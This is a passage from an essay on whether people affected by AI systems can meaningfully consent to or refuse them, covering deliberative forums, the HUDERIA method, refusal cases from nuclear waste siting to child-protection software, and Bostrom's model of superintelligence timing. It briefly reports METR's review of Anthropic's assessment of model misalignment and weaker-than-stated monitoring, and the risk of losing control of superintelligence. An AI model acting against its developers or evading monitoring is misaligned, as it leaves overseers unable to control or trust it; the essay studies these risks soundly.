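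Voluntariness is the easiest of the three to get wrong. Managers might tell the panel that they will close the night clinic if the panel refuses the software. The panel needs to know this if the clinic really can't run without the software, but it is a threat if the managers would close the clinic to punish a refusal. The panel can't tell which is true unless it can see the hospital's budget. The managers would also have to ask the panel before signing the contract, while refusing was still easy.

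### Whether using a product is consenting to it

AI companies might answer that they already have the public's permission, because people keep choosing their products. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. The argument runs:

1. People who use a product of their own free will accept its risks.
2. A very large share of the public uses AI products of their own free will.
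3. So a very large share of the public has accepted the risks of AI.

The first premise is plausible for small risks that users know about and bear themselves. Someone who knows that chatbots make mistakes, but still plans a holiday with one, has little reason to complain if it sends them to a closed museum. The premise is less plausible when users don't know the risks, and hardly any users have read a developer's safety tests. Some use also isn't voluntary in the relevant sense, such as when a manager requires an employee to use a chatbot.

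The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. Using a product can at most waive the user's own complaint. People who buy cigarettes don't consent to the smoke on behalf of everyone else in the room. A translator who loses her work to a chatbot may never have used one, and a patient whose nurse consults the triage software KATE isn't its user. Even willing users have consented only to the product they tried, not to whatever the company releases next.

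High usage is still evidence of something. It suggests that a product benefits many people, and they have a stake in keeping it.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked the public for its opinions, but Anthropic has. According to Landemore, the company used an AI interviewer in 2025 to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, within a week, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. But those questions took the product's release for granted. The narrower complaint that the companies released their systems without the public's permission is correct.

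### What people can judge after deliberation

Even a group with full information might judge it badly. Deliberative forums are meant to prevent this. Organisers give ordinary people balanced information and let them question experts and discuss the matter in small groups before asking for their views.

Landemore, a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies, thinks Meta's Community Forums have shown that this can work on a large scale. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss bullying and harassment in Meta's virtual-reality platform. In 2023 and 2024 the company ran two more forums, both on generative AI, each with over 1,000 people from several countries. Participants discussed how open chatbots should be with users, how chatbots should handle cultural sensitivities, and how long companies should keep people's data.

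These forums show that a company can get thousands of strangers to discuss a technical product, but they are weaker evidence that the strangers judged it well. Landemore reports the number of participants but not how their opinions changed. Even a change of opinion wouldn't show good judgment, since people can change their minds for the worse. A better study would survey the same people before and after deliberation, compare them with similar people who hadn't deliberated, and check whether those who changed their minds had understood the facts. Meta's questions were also mostly about how its products should behave, which lay people need the least technical help to answer.

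Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment went further and tested a model trained on the public's principles. About 1,000 Americans contributed the principles in 2023, and Landemore reports that the model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of the company's standard model. Much as the rule of thumb suggests, the public chose the aims, and engineers trained the model and measured the results. At least on that measure, the public's lack of expertise did no damage. But participants didn't have to judge whether a model was safe enough to release, and the experiment didn't commit Anthropic to anything. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude, which a small internal team wrote with input from Claude and a few outside experts.

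There is decent evidence that companies can collect usable judgements about values from lay people, but much less that lay people can weigh a serious risk of harm. Jurors do something similar when they convict someone on DNA evidence that none of them could have analysed. But a jury hears from both sides, so a patients' panel that heard only from the hospital's supplier would be more like a jury that heard only from the prosecution.

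Some organisers will want AI to do the explaining, since it is cheap and can answer any number of questions. Landemore proposes a worldwide consultation run through the big chatbots, though she acknowledges the danger. An investigation by *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that some models' values were more secular or more individualist than those of any of those countries. If the developer of a triage system used its own chatbot to brief patients, the conflict of interest would be even clearer.

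### The Council of Europe's method

Panels also need material to deliberate on, and one model for preparing it is the Council of Europe's HUDERIA, which grades harms partly by their scale and reversibility. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) proposes the method in detail, along with three related processes.

First, the team behind an AI project answers a set of questions about the system and its setting. Simple rules turn the answers into a report on the risk factors and what the team must do about them. The team then identifies the stakeholders, reflects on how its own position might affect its view of them, and decides how to involve them. In the next step, HUDERIA itself, the team and the stakeholders look for harms the team has missed, judge how severe each is, plan how to reduce them, and set up ways for people to get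 redress. They repeat the assessment as the system or its surroundings change. Finally, the team writes an "assurance case", a structured argument that the system meets stated goals such as safety and fairness, with evidence for each claim.

The assurance case could be the most useful part for a patients' panel. Without knowing how the model works, a panel member can ask what evidence supports the claim that the software is safe for people with unusual symptoms, and notice if there is none. The joint assessment of severity also suits a field where facts and values are hard to separate, because patients can object that the team is counting the wrong harms before the assessment is finished.

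Leslie and colleagues were answering a brief from a Council of Europe working group that included the beginnings of a rule for when to stop an AI system. Following the precautionary principle, which favours acting against serious dangers before they are certain, the method was to identify uses that "trigger pre-emptive measures where high risks" to human rights, democracy or the rule of law exist and nobody can mitigate them. These measures could presumably range from a delay to a ban.

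A rule like this would keep the burden of proof on the hospital, which would have to stop or change the project if it couldn't reduce the danger to the 200. But deciding whether a risk is high, and whether anyone can mitigate it, takes judgement. If nurses rechecked the ranking of each of the 200, the extra deaths among them would fall from four to one. People could still disagree about whether the hospital had then mitigated the risk or whether one avoidable death in 200 was still a high risk. The rule could also do harm if it were applied without considering the twelve patients the system would save.

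The bigger weakness is that the project team applies the rule, and the team wants the project to succeed. Leslie and colleagues wrote their framework for the designers, developers and users of AI systems. Stakeholders help to find and grade the harms, but they don't run the process. HUDERIA would prepare the people affected well to decide, but it would be a poor substitute for their decision.

### What companies withhold

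All of this assumes the developer shares the evidence. Anthropic publishes long reports on the risks of its models, but its dealings with METR show that outsiders can still miss a lot.

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 report said AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a confidential version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but also admitted that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but it would have left readers more confident than Anthropic was that the speed-up was below a factor of 2.

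METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why the difference mattered. METR had seen the private version and other confidential data. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Another part of the August report covered the risk that a model would act against its developers' intentions when a lot was at stake. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing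 examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even someone who read the whole public version would have formed too favourable a view of that monitoring.

The redactions in METR's November assessment went further. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models, on well-specified tasks, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

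This gap separates companies from outsiders more than experts from lay people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, points out that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. They are some of the best-informed people outside the companies, but they lacked access, which a company can grant. A company that withholds evidence is therefore in a weak position to argue that outsiders know too little to decide.

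Anthropic said it made the November redactions because the material could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious people and that some is commercially sensitive. The first two reasons are respectable. If publishing a training method sped up every rival, the public might be in more danger. But redacting it also protects Anthropic's lead, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each motive influenced the decision.

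The reason for secrecy is also stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. A drug company may keep its manufacturing process secret, but not the side effects. Similarly, a developer can have good grounds for hiding how it built a system, but much weaker grounds for hiding what the system does to people. If Mednition published how often KATE misjudges patients of different ages, it wouldn't help an attacker, and it wouldn't help a competitor much. Evidence about gaps in monitoring is a harder case, because the public can use it to judge how safe they are, but an attacker could also use it to decide where to strike.

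### Advisers who see the confidential evidence

When a developer has good reason for secrecy, affected people could appoint an adviser to read everything in confidence and tell them what she thinks, much as a doctor explains a scan that her patient can't read.

Anthropic has gone some way towards this. In October 2026 it gave a METR team access close to what its own risk staff have, including company laptops and office space. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The terms are also better than before, when Anthropic could veto the October review altogether, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. For the November assessment it could redact any non-public information. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic can't block publication and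 can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customers' data and details of how its models are built, according to Сизов's Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

Such advisers can change what the public reads. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, then published its original review and an updated one. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report broadly as the update described.

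The main weakness is that the adviser depends on the company. Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the November work, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models and needed Anthropic's permission to be in the building. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped one planned check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have covered how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, which is probably among the first things a worried public would ask about. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

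METR disclosed these problems itself, which is a reason to trust it, but other advisers may be less candid. It would be better if the affected group chose the adviser, someone other than the developer paid, and the law required the developer to provide access until the work was finished. The group should also write down its questions before the adviser starts, so that everybody can see which ones the adviser couldn't answer. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. A second adviser could repeat the first one's tests and show where two competent people disagree.

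Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then see the unredacted evidence even if the company objected. That would solve the problem of access better than any voluntary deal, but a legislature represents all citizens and may not ask the questions that a particular group of patients or claimants would.

An adviser should stick to questions that evidence can answer. She can tell the 200 that the hospital's estimate of their risk is sound, or that it is based on too few cases. If she also tells them the risk is worth taking, she is making the decision they hired her to inform. If she reports that the answer depends on evidence she isn't free to describe, they might allow a small trial or refuse. Similarly, a patient can turn down a drug because its maker won't publish the results, without having to prove that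 the results were bad.

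## What happened where affected people could refuse

Few people have been able to refuse an AI system the way a patient can refuse a drug from a maker they distrust. Communities have sometimes been able to refuse other risky technologies, and some of the best records of this come from the search for places to bury nuclear waste. In AI, the closest examples involve employees and screenwriters. Parents assessed by child-protection software could not refuse it, although one state dropped its tool anyway.

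| Case | Who could refuse | Who could override them | What they decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste in Sweden | The municipal council | The government, in narrow circumstances | Two northern municipalities withdrew, and Östhammar agreed | Construction began in 2025 |
| Nuclear waste in Finland | The municipal council | Nobody | Eurajoki agreed | The operator got a licence in 2026 |
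| Nuclear waste in Nevada | The state's governor | Congress, by simple majorities | He refused | Congress overrode him, but the site never opened |
| Modified mosquitoes in Florida | Nobody, but residents had advisory votes | The mosquito-control board | The nearest neighbourhood said no and the county said yes | The trial went ahead on other islands |
| Monitoring software in Germany | The works council | A conciliation board | It varies by workplace | The two sides usually have to bargain |
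| AI in Hollywood scripts | The writers' union, by striking | Nobody | It accepted AI on conditions | The contract expired in May 2026 |
| Child-protection software in the US | No parent | Not applicable | Parents had no vote | Oregon dropped its tool, and Allegheny County kept its own despite criticism |

### Swedish towns and nuclear waste

In the early 1980s the Swedish nuclear industry drilled test holes at about ten places to find the best rock for a permanent store of spent fuel. *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management*, a history of the search, reports that the industry didn't tell residents why it was drilling. People formed protest groups at seventeen of the planned sites. At Kynnefjäll, near the west coast, protesters guarded the approach roads day and night for almost twenty years, and nobody ever drilled there. The industry's waste company, SKB, now tells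 visitors that "you can't just turn up with a digger", according to nuclear-news' *UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) visit to Sweden's radioactive waste facilities* (2026).

In 1992 SKB wrote to all 286 Swedish municipalities asking for volunteers. Only two, Storuman and Malå in the sparsely populated north, soon agreed to a feasibility study. After the studies, 71% of voters in Storuman (1995) and 54% in Malå (1997) chose to withdraw. SKB complained that 55% of Storuman's voters had made up their minds when they first heard of the plan, and concluded that they had voted on emotion. But SKB had also decided early, since even before studying the two municipalities it believed that almost any would be suitable. Many residents wanted to know why the north should take waste from reactors in the south, a question of fairness that SKB's studies didn't address.

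SKB did better in places that already had nuclear facilities. Östhammar, home of the Forsmark power plant, took four weeks to accept a feasibility study. NucNet's *Municipality Approves Repository Plans Paving Way For Gov't Go-Ahead* (2020) reports that its council approved the repository in October 2020 by 38 votes to 7, with three abstentions. Residents seem to have agreed with the council. *Swedish community votes 'yes' for a Geological Disposal Facility*, a British government news story, reports that 82% of respondents to the municipality's poll that year were in favour.

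The council could have said no. The government may permit a nuclear facility only if the host municipality's council approves, as the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste explains in *The licensing process*. But for nuclear waste, the law lets the government override a refusal in the national interest, unless another municipality might be more willing or a better site might exist. This gave municipalities something close to precedence in law. SKB had made the override hard to use by insisting that suitable rock could be found all over Sweden, and in 1997 the environment minister assured the municipalities that the government didn't see an override as an acceptable answer to local opposition, so in practice they had a veto.

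Oskarshamn, which was to host the plant that seals the fuel in canisters, used its position to bargain. It got up to 2 million kronor a year from the national Nuclear Waste Fund and hired its own advisers, some of whom had worked for SKB or the regulator. It let SKB build an underground laboratory only on condition that nobody would ever store waste there. It took 17 months to accept a feasibility study. Its power to refuse was useful even though it approved SKB's application in 2018.

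The Swedish approach had drawbacks. SKB first looked for the best rock, but later looked for a willing town whose rock was good enough. The Swedish Geological Survey thought SKB had too little evidence to say that suitable rock was common, and the nuclear inspectorate warned that SKB might seem to be playing municipalities off against one another. SKB replied that good engineering mattered more to safety than finding the best rock. The residents of Östhammar couldn't settle that disagreement by voting, and no one could consult the people who will live above the waste in 10,000 years.

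Also, only the host municipality had a veto. Waste bound for Malå would have had to cross two other municipalities, and both had said they wouldn't allow it through.

### Finland and Nevada

Finland gave the host municipality a veto that the government couldn't override. In January 2000 the council of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear power plant, approved a repository for used nuclear fuel by 20 votes to 7. In a presentation on the decision, Jalonen (2014) says that people were used to nuclear facilities, had benefited from them and expected more jobs. In October 2026 the Finnish government licensed the site, the world's first such repository to get an operating licence, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The operator still can't bury any fuel until the regulator has inspected the site, so the project needs an independent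 safety check as well as the town's agreement.

Nevada had a weaker power to refuse. After President Bush endorsed a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in 2002, the state's governor could veto it, but a majority in both houses of Congress could override him (PBS, 2002). The governor submitted his objection on 8 April. The House overrode it by 306 votes to 117. In the Senate, the plan survived a procedural vote by 60 to 39 and then passed on a voice vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate OKs Nevada Nuclear Waste Site*. Public Law 107-200 (2002), which approved the site, took effect on 23 July.

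The government had already spent 12 years and $6.8 billion studying Yucca Mountain, but it has never buried any waste there. Nevada went to court, and its senator Harry Reid, who became majority leader in 2007, worked to cut off the project's funding. The Obama administration then abandoned the project. *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (Patteson, 2026) describes the site as unfinished and abandoned nearly 40 years after its designation. More than 95,000 metric tons of waste have piled up around the country (Patteson, 2026, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*). The Trump administration now wants to store waste in willing states, according to *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026).

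Differences other than the power to refuse may help explain why projects were built where communities could refuse them and stalled where the community was overruled. The override did fail to end the dispute in Nevada, but Nevada has no nuclear power plants, so it had no local nuclear industry that people knew and depended on. Congress had also singled the state out in 1987, when it stopped considering other sites.

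The veto also belonged to different levels of government, the municipality in Östhammar and the state in Nevada. Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, later supported the project while the state opposed it. If the county had held the veto, it might have accepted the project. Whether "the affected people" refused Yucca Mountain therefore depends on whether the term refers to the county or the state.

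### A neighbourhood against its county

The opposite disagreement arose in the Florida Keys in 2016, when the British company Oxitec wanted to release genetically modified male mosquitoes in Key Haven, a small neighbourhood near Key West. Males don't bite, and their offspring would die before adulthood, which would reduce the number of mosquitoes that could spread dengue and Zika. The FDA had found that the trial was unlikely to significantly affect the environment, but some residents still didn't want to be the first Americans to live with the modified mosquitoes.

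That November, Key Haven and the wider county, Monroe, voted on separate questions. About 65% of Key Haven's voters opposed the trial, and about 58% of the county's voters supported it. Both votes were advisory, and the decision belonged to the five elected commissioners of the local mosquito-control district. Most of them had promised to follow the voters, but the promise didn't cover what they would do if the voters disagreed. Eleven days after the votes, the board voted 3 to 2 to approve a trial outside Key Haven.

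Oxitec later replaced its mosquito with a version in which only the female offspring die. The Environmental Protection Agency, which had taken over from the FDA, permitted a trial in 2020. The board approved it by 4 votes to 1, and releases began in 2021 on Cudjoe Key, Ramrod Key and Vaca Key. Residents of those islands had taken part in the county vote but, unlike Key Haven's, never got a separate vote.

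The compromise resembles exempting the 200 patients from the invented hospital's ranking system. Key Haven avoided the trial and the county still got one. But exempting a patient doesn't pass her risk to anyone else, while moving the trial exposed people elsewhere to whatever danger it carried. That hardly matters if the danger was negligible, but if Key Haven's objection was a good one, the people of Cudjoe Key were equally entitled to make it.

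### German works councils

Employees in Germany have something close to a legal veto over some AI systems. In a private workplace with at least five permanent employees, the staff can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads "designed to" broadly, so the rule covers any technology that could monitor staff, including most software that logs what people do, even if the employer has no plans to use it that way.

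If the council and the employer can't agree, either can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision binds both, so the council can delay a system and bargain over its terms, but can't block it forever if the board finds the employer's proposal fair. Patients and hospitals have no similar board to settle their disputes.

Since 2021 the law has also let a council that must assess an AI system bring in an expert at the employer's expense without proving that it needs one.

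Two court cases show how far the power extends. In 2016 the Federal Labour Court held that a blood-donation service needed its works council's agreement before it let visitors post comments on its Facebook page, because people could use the comments to criticise named employees. In January 2024 a Hamburg court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they typed and so wasn't monitoring them.

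The Hamburg decision follows from the purpose of the rule, which protects employees from surveillance but doesn't give them a general say over AI. Section 87 wouldn't let a works council refuse a translation system that didn't monitor anyone, even if it threatened the translators' jobs. Other parts of the law do give employees some protection when a company cuts jobs, though. The council also doesn't represent people outside the company. In a private German hospital, it could delay triage software that recorded each nurse's decisions, but patients would have no say in whether the hospital used it. Fewer than half of Germany's private-sector employees have a works council.

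### The Hollywood writers

American screenwriters had no legal right to refuse AI, so their union, the Writers Guild of America, went on strike on 2 May 2023 over pay, staffing and AI. The strike lasted 148 days, and members then ratified a new contract by 8,435 votes to 90.

The contract lets a writer use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require her to. If the company gives her AI-generated material, it has to tell her that AI generated it. AI output also doesn't count as "literary material", so a company can't use a machine-written draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The two sides didn't settle whether companies may train AI on writers' scripts, and the union reserved the right to argue that they may not.

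The union won these terms by collectively refusing to work. The terms let each writer refuse to use AI, but one writer's refusal doesn't stop anyone else from using it.

The writers' power depended on the studios needing them. It was also temporary, because the contract ran only until 1 May 2026 and the union had to bargain over AI again that year. If studios could produce acceptable scripts without writers, a strike would worry them much less, so this kind of veto could be weakest when AI threatens writers most. Many camera operators, drivers and caterers, who had no vote on the strike, also lost months of work.

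### Parents under investigation

Child-protection software raises a harder problem, because some of the people it affects may be dangerous to others. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect or abuse, the tool uses county records to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 20, how likely the child is to be in foster care within two years. A hotline worker considers this score when deciding whether to send an investigator.

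Parents can't opt out of the score. The county held public meetings and commissioned an ethical review before the launch, but made the decision itself. In April 2022 the Associated Press reported Carnegie Mellon University research that found the tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for investigation in its early years. Hotline workers had disagreed with its scores about a third of the time. County officials replied that workers can always override the tool, and kept using it.

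Oregon had built a similar tool, partly inspired by Allegheny's. Weeks after the Associated Press published its report, the state's child-welfare agency told staff that it would stop using the tool at the end of June 2022 and switch to a more conventional method of structured assessment to reduce racial disparities. Officials dropped the tool without any refusal from parents, after reporters and researchers had criticised Allegheny's.

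One good reason not to give each parent a veto is that a father who was beating his son would refuse the score, even though the son has more at stake. Because of this conflict of interest, the father should not make this decision for his son.

This reason applies to individual cases, not to the decision to use the tool. Most parents reported to a hotline are not violent, and they can reasonably object to software that sends investigators to the wrong homes. A body that decided whether to use such a tool could include parents whose cases had closed, adults who grew up in foster care, and independent advocates for children. They would probably disagree, and they should, because a missed case of abuse and a needless investigation harm different people.

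Allegheny has shown that individual refusal is possible when a model is used to offer help. Its Hello Baby programme uses a predictive model to decide which families of newborns to offer extra support, and parents can opt out. A mother who opts out gives up the offer without blocking an investigation that somebody else's safety may depend on.

### Why organisations drop AI systems

Oregon's decision raises the question of how often objections from affected people stop an AI system. In *To Build or Not to Build*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched the 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped". They found 143 candidates and kept the 91 in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system.

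Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions to abandon a system. Stakeholder feedback, which includes public backlash, criticism by advocacy groups and press investigations, contributed to about half (the paper gives both 45 and 48), and legal concerns contributed to nearly as many. However, organisations had already deployed 77 of the 91 systems before abandoning them. Most of the people affected in those cases objected to something that was already happening to them, which is very different from giving or refusing permission beforehand.

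An incident database collects scandals, so it is bound to make ethics and protest look important. Chappidi and Singh therefore also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems. Respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been abandoned. Development problems, such as poor data or a model that didn't work well, were the most common, coming up in 14 of these 17 cases. Lack of resources and internal dynamics each came up in nine, stakeholder feedback in eight, and ethical concerns in only three. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that organisations often drop AI projects for reasons unrelated to the people affected.

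Cost can also matter when the publicized objections to a system are ethical. Critics objected that Stanford's language model Alpaca could spread misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it. People who want to stop a system but have no veto may have more success making it expensive to run than showing that it is unethical.

In 2019, the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn planned to replace tenants' keys with facial recognition. The tenants worried that the system would misread women and people of colour, and that the landlord would use it to collect evidence for evictions. They protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan, as Gilman recounts in *Democratizing AI*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society. The tenants had no veto, so they needed organisers, lawyers and a great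 deal of time to succeed. People on benefits or awaiting an asylum decision would find such a campaign much harder.

Such a victory may not last. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases because the system had come back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video-surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. A formal veto would at least settle whether a deployer had to ask for approval again after changing one feature or moving to another city.

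### What companies do and what the law requires

Official guidance recommends giving people much more than a chance to protest after a decision. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance power over decisions.

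Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Asked about a particular system, 32% of respondents said it affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% had involved any such people. 28% said it affected the general public, and 4% had involved the public. So at most one in seven teams that said their system affected the public had involved the public. Teams were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it.

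The companies mostly wanted to know whether the product would sell. The most common reason for involving people was to understand their needs, which 58% of respondents chose, while 11% wanted to give power to the people affected. Companies usually brought in outsiders to test a prototype or an interface, after deciding what the system was for. None of the interviewees had worked with users or other affected people to decide a system's purpose.

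The survey has weaknesses. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They couldn't filter directly for AI workers, so they relied on screening questions. The ten interviewees had volunteered and seem to have cared more than most about involving outsiders. That makes their accounts more worrying, since companies with less sympathetic staff probably do even less.

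Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. Deployers will also have to tell people when a system on the Act's high-risk list makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Public hospitals and other public bodies will have to write a fundamental-rights assessment, as will companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

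None of these duties gives anybody the power to refuse. After the 2026 amendment, they apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The Act allows national laws that protect workers better, so German works councils keep their powers. An employee in Hamburg could then use her works council to delay software that monitors her, while a benefit claimant in the same city would get a notice.

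### Participation for show

Gilman warns that officials can use public participation as "window dressing" for a policy they have already chosen. She also says that technology companies' advisory councils may improve products but don't empower the communities those products affect. A process is for show if nothing the participants say could change the decision.

Much of the evidence supports the charge against companies. Outsiders who are brought in only when the interface is ready to test have no say in whether the system should exist. One of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Another sign is a company that consults people after it has signed the contract. Gilman recommends involving the public from the first decision to adopt an AI tool, before decision-makers become attached to a plan.

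This isn't a reason to dismiss all participation. Gilman cites a review of environmental decisions that found public participation was associated, on average, with better results. That could be partly because well-run agencies are more likely to consult people properly. But she also notes that having to consult the public can lead agencies to abandon projects it is likely to oppose.

A steering committee of two SKB managers and two local politicians led each Swedish feasibility study, and SKB paid for it. Critics on an advisory group called the process "pseudo-democracy", and they had a point, since the municipality was supposed to judge SKB's work but was helping to run it. The studies may have been partly for show, but when residents voted no in referendums, SKB left. A power to refuse at the end can make up for a poor process earlier on, while even a very good discussion gives people little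 protection if the organisers can ignore it.

The best way to check a consultation is to ask what would have happened if the participants had said no. If a hospital can't answer, or says it would have bought the software anyway, it should describe the exercise as market research rather than a consultation.

### How the cases were selected

The Nordic votes can't show that communities generally accept a risk once they have the power to refuse it. SKB looked for volunteers across the whole country, and both northern volunteers that reached the study stage withdrew. The towns that agreed already had nuclear power plants. Two of the largest private employers in Östhammar, which has about 22,400 inhabitants, are the power plant and SKB itself, according to Östhammar Municipality (2024). Familiarity with nuclear power may have helped residents judge the risk, or dependence on the industry may have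 made it harder to refuse, and the vote is consistent with both explanations. A deployer of triage software also can't search a whole country for willing patients, because it has to serve whoever arrives.

Cases also become famous because people fought over them. The news rarely covers a works council that quietly negotiates better terms for a piece of software, or a company that never proposes a system because it expects a refusal. Not proposing a system could prevent a harm or lose a benefit, and either would usually go unreported. Chappidi and Singh found so few abandoned systems partly because organisations seldom document the projects they give up.

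Even a complete list of refusals wouldn't show whether they were wise. To judge Oregon's decision, we would need to know how many children were harmed after the state dropped its tool, how many families avoided a needless investigation, and what both numbers would have been if the state had kept it. A hospital group could learn more by giving patients' councils a veto at randomly chosen hospitals and comparing deaths, delays and complaints there with those at its other hospitals.

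These cases are also little help in deciding when somebody should override a refusal. When Storuman refused the waste, the fuel stayed in interim storage, and when Key Haven refused the mosquitoes, the trial moved elsewhere. Neither refusal is known to have caused a death. None of these communities was in the position of the 200 patients, whose refusal would lead to other patients' deaths.

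## When everyone is affected: consent to superintelligence

When Storuman refused Sweden's nuclear waste, the rest of the country carried on as before. But nobody could avoid the effects of superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. It might kill everyone if people lost control of it, or, if it went well, cure diseases even in people who had campaigned against it. Since everyone alive would be affected, there is little need to argue about who should get a vote, but people would have very different things to gain and lose.

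### Surgery for a fatal condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make extinction by AI a serious subject with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette. A person can stay healthy by declining to play, but humanity has no such option, because about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die during bypass surgery but will probably die within months without it.

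His simplest model offers one choice, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year, and at that constant rate people would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

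*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the two limits would rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

The arithmetic is correct, so the result depends on the assumptions:

- Only people alive today count. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, but the model gives that no weight.
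- Every year of life is worth the same, so 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40.
- Failure means that everyone dies at once, and nothing worse happens to anybody.
- Success helps everyone immediately, rich or poor.
- Nobody can wait for a safer version.

Bostrom says he wanted to see what follows from the first assumption, and he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth about ethics. He also concedes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although under the second assumption the toss is as good as refusing it.

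His later models drop the last assumption. Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. He calculates that the best time to launch would then be in about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is more than nine years. He thinks the most useful pause would usually be short and come late, when the system exists and researchers can test it.

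The eight-month figure looks much too low. In that model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*(d − s) ÷ (d + r)*

where *d* is the yearly death rate before the launch, *s* is the death rate after a success, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom sets *d* at 2.5%, because someone who faces that risk every year will live another 40 years on average. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so a short delay costs far fewer lives than the model supposes. With a death rate of 0.9%, to allow for today's population growing older, the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to about 7% instead of 19%. That would take nearly ten years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his exact numbers, and this is a good reason to follow his advice.

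### The patient's preferences

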